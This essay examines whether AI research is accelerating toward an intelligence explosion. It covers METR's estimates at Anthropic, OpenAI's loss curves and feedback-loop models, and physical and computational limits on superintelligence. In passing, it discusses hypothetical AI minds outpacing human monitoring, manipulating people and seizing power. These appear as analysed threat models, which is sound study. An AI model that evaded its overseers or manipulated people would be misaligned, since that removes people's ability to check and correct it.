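Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks whether an intelligence explosion has actually happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience it. He imagines a society of software minds living on ever faster computers. If everything in their world speeds up equally, a year of research still takes them a year by their own clocks, so they feel no acceleration. People outside could at first record the minds' activity and replay it slowly, but they would fall further and further behind, and eventually they could monitor only rough physical properties of the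 machines. The minds would also have good reason to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise.

His doubt applies mainly to the extreme case of intelligence going to infinity, which outsiders could not observe. He accepts that they would see thinking speed up and perhaps intelligence rise, up to a point, and that they would notice if the computers kept spreading and competed with them for matter and energy.

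### Checking what nobody could find

People outside can also set a problem and check the answer, which is often far easier than finding it. For example, anyone with a calculator can check the product of two large numbers, but a computer may take years to find the two numbers from their product.

One example is the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim in algebra that certain polynomial formulas can always be undone by another polynomial formula. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, a mathematician need only calculate one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found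 by brute force.

Long proofs are harder to check by hand, but programs such as Lean, the best known, can test whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Users need only make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean. People don't have to be as good at topology as the model to know that the proof is correct.

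Machines have solved problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so the critic can't say that all superhuman ability is beyond measurement. But this only ranks the machines above the mathematicians on those problems, without showing by how much. A success rate on a list of open problems would come closer to an amount, but it would depend heavily on the list, because some open problems have defeated generations of mathematicians and others have had hardly any attention.

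Checked proofs also don't measure the work that comes before and after the proof, such as choosing a problem worth solving or seeing what else the result might be good for. Many of the abilities people attribute to a superintelligence don't produce anything a program can check. Forecasting contests can score predictions after the events happen, but a plan for running a country for fifty years would take fifty years to test, and even then nobody could see how the alternatives would have turned out.

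## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies say that AI has made research faster, but this is much harder to check than a proof, which a computer can verify line by line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, though none of them can yet design and build its successor alone. The loop that Good imagined also requires that AI make progress faster, and that the faster progress improve AI's research ability enough to keep the acceleration going.

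### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that Anthropic invited METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. METR does depend on these companies for access and for free use of their models.

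METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

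Part of the case rests on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had already suggested ordinary causes for such a jump. It might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the ECI, or it might have trained an unusually large model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use. A larger model brings future progress forward, but Anthropic cannot make every model five times larger than the last.

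dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. That is still an acceleration, though a smaller one than METR's.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, but thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible,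 but publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of what was hidden has several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's private figures give METR's estimate some support. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

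Mowshowitz points out that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Whether Anthropic was simply late

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the reason. The industry's best ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models also began to improve about twice as fast, but only in late 2025.

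If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. But each company's pace has doubled only once, at a different time. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's doubling may have the same cause as OpenAI's, and came a year or so later because Anthropic was slower to use reinforcement learning at scale.

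There is good evidence for the first half of this story. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributes to reasoning models. METR's figure of 1.4 also fits this story, because when the comparison includes all developers, the earlier trend already contains OpenAI's speed-up and the measured acceleration is smaller.

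METR's account is partly compatible with this. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI assistance could have kept it going. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster pace after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause, so a new training method can apparently sustain a doubled pace for some time without their help. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning and may have good grounds for rejecting the rival explanation, but the published evidence does not rule it out. If Anthropic's pace keeps increasing without another new training method, nostalgebraist's explanation will be much less plausible.

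### Two loss curves

OpenAI's evidence is pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores. In November it published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, which is the sort of disclosure Anthropic's redactions were meant to avoid.

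In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and has risen by about 17% a year since.

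The break matters more than the exact ratio. Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the ratio as four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines.

*gw's Shortform* (2026) gives a fairly mundane explanation for the break. For two years OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Then, in about March 2026, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply methods it had already developed to computing power it had already bought. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for another very large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but considers it the default explanation.

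The numbers roughly fit gw's explanation. If two years of postponed gains and half a year of ordinary ones arrive within six months, loss falls five times as fast as usual, which is within METR's range. If OpenAI's improvements were postponed, the old rate is also too low a baseline, which would raise the ratio further. On gw's account, the curve should soon become less steep as the backlog runs out.

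On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference comes from the years before, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different texts, so their curves aren't directly comparable. Still, a flat stretch followed by a steep fall at OpenAI, and a steadier fall at Anthropic, is roughly what one would expect from gw's explanation, though that explanation doesn't show why Anthropic's loss would have fallen faster at all.

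Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026, although one would expect benchmark scores to jump if models suddenly became much better at predicting text. In a research note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich offered a possible reason for the lack of a jump. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more text while working on a problem, and this ability can improve even when loss (the error in predicting text) barely changes. That may be why o1 scores so much higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. If OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of this extra text, and its recent gains mostly from lower loss, the scores could have risen smoothly throughout.

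The note presents a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than its full reports. If the hypothesis is right, neither loss nor benchmark trends can reliably measure acceleration on their own. Loss misses much of what companies gained from reasoning models, and a benchmark trend can stay straight when one source of progress replaces another.

### What the agents can do alone

The loop may also show up in the research work itself. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed without human help on tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

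Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so a change in the success rate may not reflect only a change in the agents' ability. A doubling of the rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers now give them harder tasks, and overstates it if researchers have learnt to pick tasks that suit them.

Even taking the 46% figure at face value, a researcher with a fixed list of such tasks would finish it only 1.85 times as fast if agents did 46% of them without taking any of the researcher's time. Writing instructions and checking results would reduce that speedup. But agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which suggests that agents do a great deal of this extra work.

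Choosing which experiment to run is a rarer skill than running it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill in AI models with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent carried the experiments out, so better programming could not raise a model's score. The paper compared models with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently, and the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

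This result is important because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that AI researchers could speed up research much. But eight tasks are a small sample, and the best choices in a task short enough for a test can differ from those in a laboratory's year-long project. A researcher at an AI company also has to decide which problem is worth working on.

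### How much faster the researchers are

People who use AI at work usually report large benefits. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, and has some doubts about the size of the reported gains in general.

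Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead based his estimate on the amount of code merged. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean that they did eight times as much research. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher gets done. That assumption is a weak point, since AI systems can easily produce longer code for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

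Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress to the help that researchers must be getting. Cotra did not take part in METR's study at Anthropic and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument goes like this:

1. A model's overall capability depends on how much computing power went into training it and on how well its developers' methods use that power. If computing power grows as before and overall progress doubles, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast. For example, if they used to supply 60% of progress, they now have to supply 1.6 units where they once supplied 0.6, which is 2.7 times as much. Cotra allows for a range from two to three.
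2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments follows its old trend, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed. The researchers must then be four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the speed-up may have to be about tenfold.

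Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold, which falls within Cotra's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the range is wide and the survey gives reason to distrust such reports. Also, if Anthropic's progress doubled mainly because of reinforcement learning, much less of the doubling is left for the calculation to explain.

In the subtitle of her essay, Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation shows that compounding is hard. With the 60% from the example, researchers must be about 7 times as fast to double the pace of progress, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas, and 36 times as fast to quadruple it. *TasteVal* suggests a way around this, since making each experiment 2.3 times as informative would help as much as having 2.3 times the computing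 power for experiments. Training a large model still takes months, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how much depends on that delay.

### How strong the loop is

A feedback loop can speed up research without causing an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu 2026) expresses the condition for an explosion in terms of elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI systems raises research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more research effort makes AI systems 0.6% better. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so a 10% improvement leads to another of 3%, then 0.9%, and so on, for a total of about 14%. At a strength of 1, each improvement leads to another just as large, so the process continues without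 outside help.

Wu's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves but are getting stronger. Two of the paper's co-authors are METR researchers, who explained in a note (METR, 2026) that they want to know whether to expect an acceleration because METR has to forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

Naam (2026) uses this model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* and concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI helps to improve AI and expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies. He doubts there will be an explosion because companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace, so much of the help from better AI may go into preventing a slowdown. He also argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's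 study, published six weeks later, does not contradict this, because a single doubling of one company's pace is not runaway acceleration.

The research group Forethought expected the loop to be stronger. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put the returns ratio (doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research effort) between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. They thought that once AI systems could do all AI research, more than three years of progress would probably happen in less than one.

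These estimates are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. When machines do all the research, a 1% gain in software efficiency provides 1% more researchers, so the strength of the loop equals the returns ratio. When people do most of the work, the same gain adds much less to total research effort. With a returns ratio of 1.2, Naam's estimate would follow if doubling the efficiency of today's AI raised total effort by 6 to 12%.

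METR's results can be put on the same scale. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, it raised the rate of progress from 1.18 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, a factor of about 1.6. In the simplest version of the model, a loop of strength s multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 − s), so s is about 0.38.

| Estimate | Strength of the loop | What a 10% improvement adds up to |
|---|---|---|
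| Naam, if the loop must be ten times stronger | 0.1 | 11% |
| Naam, if it must be five times stronger | 0.2 | 12.5% |
| METR's 1.4-fold acceleration, 80% due to AI | 0.23 | 13% |
| METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, 80% due to AI | 0.38 | 16% |
| Forethought's middle value, with all research automated | 1.2 | no limit |

The METR rows are rough estimates. The loop's true strength could be higher if some gains have yet to feed back through it, or lower if the present burst fades. METR's main estimate is about two to four times as high as Naam's but still well below 1, so someone could accept METR's findings and agree with Naam that the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

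Naam and Forethought therefore disagree mostly about how the loop changes as people drop out of it. If AI does its share of the work instantly, cutting the human share from 100% to 50% doubles the speed of research, and so does cutting it from 10% to 5%. The last few percentage points matter more than all the earlier ones, so measuring the loop while people still do much of the work can badly underestimate what follows. It can also create a false expectation of an explosion if machines cannot do the last few percent of the work.

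The other big assumption is how much research depends on experiments. Suppose researchers estimated a returns ratio of 1.2 from years in which companies' computing power grew along with their staff. If experiments matter as much as researchers, as Cotra assumes, doubling only the number of AI researchers raises total research effort by 41%, and the ratio falls to 0.6. Growth on a fixed stock of chips would slow down even if AI did all the research. For the loop to sustain itself, the original ratio would have to be above 2, or AI would have to keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment.

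Wu distinguishes narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI systems might get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Anthropic measured acceleration on well-specified tasks, so the improvement could be partly narrow. A narrow improvement can still strengthen the loop if it covers the tasks that slow AI research down, but a rising benchmark score does not show that it covers them.

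Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, thinks AI has already transformed engineering and research jobs, and expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff, because friction in the self-improvement loop reduces each gain. Small losses compound over several steps. If each of five steps passes on 80% of the gain from the one before, only about a third of the original gain remains.

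Some of these losses arise because a busy person has to read an agent's work, or because a manager has to decide which of two teams gets the same chips. These may shrink as AI takes over the reading and deciding. But a training run that takes months will delay research just as much when an AI system is waiting for the result. OpenAI's agents succeed more than three times as often at monitoring such runs as at writing the code that serves models, so for now people have to do much of the work between one improvement and the next.

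## What no intelligence could know or do

Waiting for a training run is one of many delays that intelligence cannot remove. The last step in the argument for superintelligence assumes that such limits lie well above the human level, so a more intelligent machine could still gain enormous knowledge and power. Critics reply that believers have forgotten the limits altogether.

### Who claims godlike powers

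In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the image of an AI with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence". He thinks people who imagine this confuse a future AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle in the universe and calculates the whole future from them. On his blog, The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among five assumptions that he says have no evidence. In *Ethical guidelines for a superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2015) reads Bostrom's book as predicting an "almost omnipotent superintelligence".

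Believers' own statements vary a good deal. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, called his machines "futuristic oracles" and wrote that they would give us "an effective deus ex machina", the god lowered onto the ancient stage to resolve the plot. He was partly joking, since he made this conditional on the machines sitting in impressive boxes. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling, but in context he meant no ceiling below the level of gifted humans. An associate editor of the book added a note that some problems, such as those of psychical research, might stump even a very good AI for a very long time.

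Vinge, who imagined "benevolent gods", also quoted with approval the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what a mind becomes when it has outgrown our comprehension. This is a low standard for a god, since a human would meet it from a dog's point of view.

Bostrom went further in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be able to "bring about almost any possible outcome" and to defeat any attempt to stop it. The technologies he thought it would probably develop include weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power and ways to end ageing and revive people frozen after death. He found it hard to think of a problem that it could not at least help to solve. "Almost omnipotent" is a fair summary, although "possible" excludes whatever the laws of physics forbid.

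Kurzweil comes closest to the critics' description. In the prologue to his book, he says that for every problem people face, they can find an idea that will let them prevail. He expects technology to realise nearly all the magic in the Harry Potter stories within a few decades, though he has doubts about reversing time. One section of the book is titled "Why Intelligence Is More Powerful than Physics". Yet in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said that intelligence becomes more God-like as it evolves but "never becomes infinite".

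So none of the four claims omniscience or omnipotence in the strict sense. The charge fits Kurzweil's faith that every problem has a solution we can find, and it fits Bostrom's 2003 article fairly well. It rests mostly on a few metaphors when applied to Good and Vinge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states that even an optimal reasoner "would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent". But Ord also admits that people who discuss self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. The critics have a stronger case against this habit than against anyone's stated beliefs.

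### How far ahead anyone can see

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, defines intelligence by its purpose, which is to predict the future and choose actions accordingly. It then argues that much of the future is out of reach for any mind. Its main example is a very simple rule:

x_t = (x_(t−1))² − 1.9

Each new value of x is the previous value squared, minus 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.82, −1.22 and −0.40, and the sequence never settles down or repeats. The paper treats x as the position of an object in metres and each step as one second.

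Suppose we measure the starting position with a small error e. After one step the error is

(x + e)² − x² = 2xe + e²

The last term is negligible while e is tiny, so each step multiplies the error by about 2x. The error grows 3.3-fold when the object is at −1.65 and shrinks by a fifth when it is at −0.40. On average the error grows exponentially, and systems in which small errors do this are called chaotic.

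With an initial error of one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast was wrong by more than 50% after 49 steps. With an initial error a million times smaller, reaching that point took 74 steps. The error therefore grew a millionfold in 25 steps, or about 1.74-fold per step.

The general rule follows from this. If the error grows by a factor g at each step, it is eg^n after n steps. The forecast fails when the error reaches some size D that we can no longer tolerate, and solving eg^n = D for n gives the forecast horizon:

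n = log(D/e) / log g

The horizon therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision. In this example, every additional decimal place adds about 4.2 steps, whether the fifth or the thirtieth. If our instruments became twice as precise every two years, we would gain about five steps in eight years. A faster computer would not extend the horizon once measurement precision was the limiting factor.

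The paper takes the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, as the smallest distance anyone could ever measure. A measurement that precise would extend the horizon to about 154 steps, just over three times as far as with an error of one ångström. In the paper's simulation of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, the same improvement extended the horizon from 1,865 to 10,394 seconds.

### Weather and brains

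Weather is the best-known chaotic system. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, no matter how good the data is or who makes the forecast.

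A fixed ceiling is stricter than the logarithmic rule, under which each extra decimal place would always add the same number of days. A ceiling can arise if small errors grow faster than large ones, which is plausible for weather because a gust lasts seconds and a storm system lasts days. If the first extra decimal place added eight days to the forecast and each later one added half as many as the one before, the added days would never total more than 16. Five or six more days of reliable forecasts would be a small gain from unlimited intelligence, though they would be worth a great deal to farmers and shipping companies.

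To make such results general, Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as a mind with any amount of computing power and memory, bound only by the laws of physics. Whatever limits this mind also limits every lesser one. Quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty at the scale of atoms unavoidable even for this mind, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things we can see.

Such a mind could still predict the statistics of many chaotic systems. In the example above, x always stays between −1.9 and 1.71, and a long simulation shows how often x falls in each part of that range. Similarly, we can predict that next July will be warmer than next January without knowing whether it will rain on a particular day. But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

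*Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that chaos may make human behaviour partly unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate us. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though researchers do not know how far this is true of the whole brain. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one reader replied that people are easy to manipulate and that human manipulators already do it well. The reply seems right to me about short-term influence, since a swindler doesn't need to know what the victim will be thinking in a month.

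### From forecasting to intelligence in general

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* draws a much wider conclusion, that machines with vastly more computing power may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Its evidence is a study of chess. The chess program Stockfish played itself for 20 moves, a hundred times, and then searched for the best next move in each of the hundred positions. Each level of search had twice the budget of the one before. Correctness was judged against the three best moves Stockfish found when it examined about 17 billion positions, which took about four hours.

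The gains from examining more positions levelled off early. Stockfish was as likely to pick an approved move after examining 8 million positions as after a billion. Beyond about half a million, each doubling of the number examined changed its choice only 5% of the time.

The study used Stockfish to evaluate Stockfish's own play. If the program misjudges a certain kind of position, a longer search may well repeat the mistake, and the study would count it as correct. The paper mentions that another program, AlphaZero, "crushed" Stockfish in a thousand-game match. Stockfish had almost no room to improve by the study's measure, so the measure must have missed whatever AlphaZero did better.

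The paper is right that looking further ahead takes much more computation. A planner with 30 options at every step has to consider 30^n sequences to look n steps ahead, so it can look only about six steps ahead if it considers a billion sequences. The number of steps again grows only with the logarithm of the computation. But a planner that can safely ignore all but three of the options at each step can look almost 19 steps ahead with the same number of sequences. Knowing what to ignore is a large part of playing chess well, and more computing power is only one way to get better at it.

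Chaos also has no bearing on mathematics, because proofs do not depend on measurement. Engineers can usually avoid it by choosing designs in which small errors stay small, such as a bridge that stands even if one beam is slightly too long. Even where chaos is unavoidable, predictions may stay accurate for long enough to be useful. The orbits of the planets are chaotic over tens of millions of years, but they are predictable over the few years a probe takes to reach Saturn.

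### Limits on computing

Some limits apply to pure thought. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever and runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about this program in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program.

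The proof rules out omniscience in the strict sense, even about mathematics. We can infer little from it about how far a machine could surpass us, because it excludes only a single method that works for all programs. Mathematicians can still settle many individual cases, and a more intelligent machine could settle more of them.

Other results give the minimum amount of work needed to solve a problem, such as sorting a list. If a program sorts by comparing two items at a time, each comparison gives a yes-or-no answer, which in the worst case rules out no more than half of the orders that are still possible. Sorting a million items can therefore take at least 18.5 million comparisons, however clever the program is. Merge sort, which von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 19 million.

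In the worst case, then, a superintelligence could save less than 3% of the comparisons, though it might still find a way to make each one faster. Human methods are not always so close to the limit. For example, AI has already found better ones for multiplying matrices.

Physics also limits computation, though the limits are very high. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. At that rate, the Sun's entire output could power about 10^47 erasures a second. Computers that never erase anything could in principle avoid this limit, and Kurzweil's book has a section on them.

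Kurzweil forecasts that machine intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than ours by the end of the century. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a trillion trillion brains would need about 5% of the Sun's output. If "powerful" refers to computation, then by this rough estimate the forecast requires either machines far more efficient than brains or a sizeable share of a star's output. This isn't physically impossible, but it would be a lot to build by 2100.

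Expansion beyond the Sun would be slow. Ord notes that our galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but that growth beyond the solar system can only be cubic. A civilisation spreading at a constant speed fills eight times the volume when it has travelled for twice as long. Each eightfold increase takes twice as long as the one before, so exponential growth cannot continue.

Ord's other limits are lower and probably matter sooner. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power much less effectively than is possible. Training data leave out much that people know but never put into words. The first AI system in the loop may also have flaws that stop its successors early. An explosion would end at the first limit it reached, so explosions that started from different systems could end at very different levels.

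### Limits on acting

A machine that knows what to do still has to get it done. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the programmer George Hotz mocks a scenario that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, asking, "Did you consider the barnacles?" His company, comma, makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he lists what goes wrong in practice: suppliers send the wrong part, chips warp in the soldering oven, and a device fails at random after 20 minutes.

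Hotz says that people can manage all these problems, but that human speed is generally not the limiting factor. Shipping from China takes three weeks, and making a chip takes three months with people hardly involved.

How much AI could speed up a project depends on how long the thinking takes now. If a team spends a year designing a device, three months waiting for its chips and three weeks on shipping, the project takes nearly 16 months. If AI could do the design work instantly, the project would take less than four months, making it about four times as fast. If the design work had taken only a month, the project would speed up by only about a quarter. In either case, a more intelligent AI would save no more time on that device.

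An AI could, however, save whole rounds of work. If the team normally needs four prototypes before the device works, an AI that gets it right the first time saves three rounds of chip-making and shipping, or about 11 months, even if the factory and the ship are no faster. Paying more would also shorten some of Hotz's delays, as he half admits when he asks whether the customer is paying for air freight. But getting the device right the first time requires knowing about the barnacles, and people usually learn that sort of thing by building something that fails.

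Pinker makes a similar point about knowledge. He says an intelligent system has to acquire it "one domain at a time", at the speed of events in the physical world. He adds that without human cooperation a superintelligence would be an "impotent brain in a vat". That is true but not very reassuring, because companies have good commercial reasons to cooperate with a machine that designs better products.

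A more intelligent player can also lose if the game is unbalanced, a case Ord mentions. In chess, for example, a perfect player with only a king will lose to any competent amateur with a king and a queen.

### Controlling what one cannot predict

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay thought it overstated the importance of prediction. One wrote that people cannot forecast the weather a month ahead but have found ways to handle whatever weather comes. Heninger and Johnson's own example of chaos is pinball, and an expert player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where it can be controlled. Another reader suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

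The rule x² − 1.9 shows how large the difference can be. It leaves an object at about −0.966 where it is, but any small error there nearly doubles with each one-second step, so the object soon drifts away. Suppose a controller measures the position once a second, to within a centimetre, and pushes the object back towards that point. The object is at most one centimetre off just after each push, and at most two centimetres off a second later. Pushes of three centimetres or less therefore keep it near that point for ever. An observer who measured to within an ångström but never pushed would lose track of the object in under a minute.

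No agent can control more than it can predict, as one reader objected, but this controller only has to predict one second ahead. The same reader raised a better objection, which is that the control has to continue. If the controller loses contact, the object drifts away. Similarly, the reader suggested, someone under the influence of a manipulative AI might recover on a nature retreat. Opponents can also correct for small disturbances and make themselves hard to predict by basing some decisions on chance.

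A small advantage may be enough to win against people. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes that a machine able to foresee share prices five seconds before its rivals could dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. The 5% adds up because a game has many moves, and over 40 of them the chance of finding at least one better move is 87%.

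Small advantages also accumulate over many contests. Someone who wins 51% of even bets has a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. In a single contest, such as a war or an election, an edge of one percentage point would hardly matter. So even if machines are only "marginally better", as the paper estimates, they could still take over markets and many jobs, as it also predicts. The estimate is more reassuring about a sudden seizure of power, which is closer to a single contest.

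The last reply is that a mind can be far from omniscient and still be far above us. One reader imagined an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, all working together and thinking at a hundred times human speed. It still could not predict whether it will rain in London a month from now, but on a rough estimate it would do as much thinking in a day or two as everyone who has ever lived. It would need about a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth if it were as efficient as the brain, so it is physically possible.

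### Forecasting contests as a test

Forecasting world events is a good place to look for a low limit on how well any intelligence can predict, because people and machines can answer the same questions and be scored against what happens. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, no forecaster can do better in the long run than to say 70%, and two good teams will get nearly the same score.

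A tie in one contest would not be enough to show that forecasting has reached its limit, though. Machines that learned from human writing and read the same news as everyone else might match the best human forecasters for a while, wherever that limit lies.

Results over several generations of AI would be more informative. If AI became much more accurate than the best human forecasters, that would show that those forecasters had been far from the limit of what can be predicted. If the two remained about equally accurate while AI kept improving at other work, the most likely explanation would be that these questions can't be forecast much better than the best people already do.

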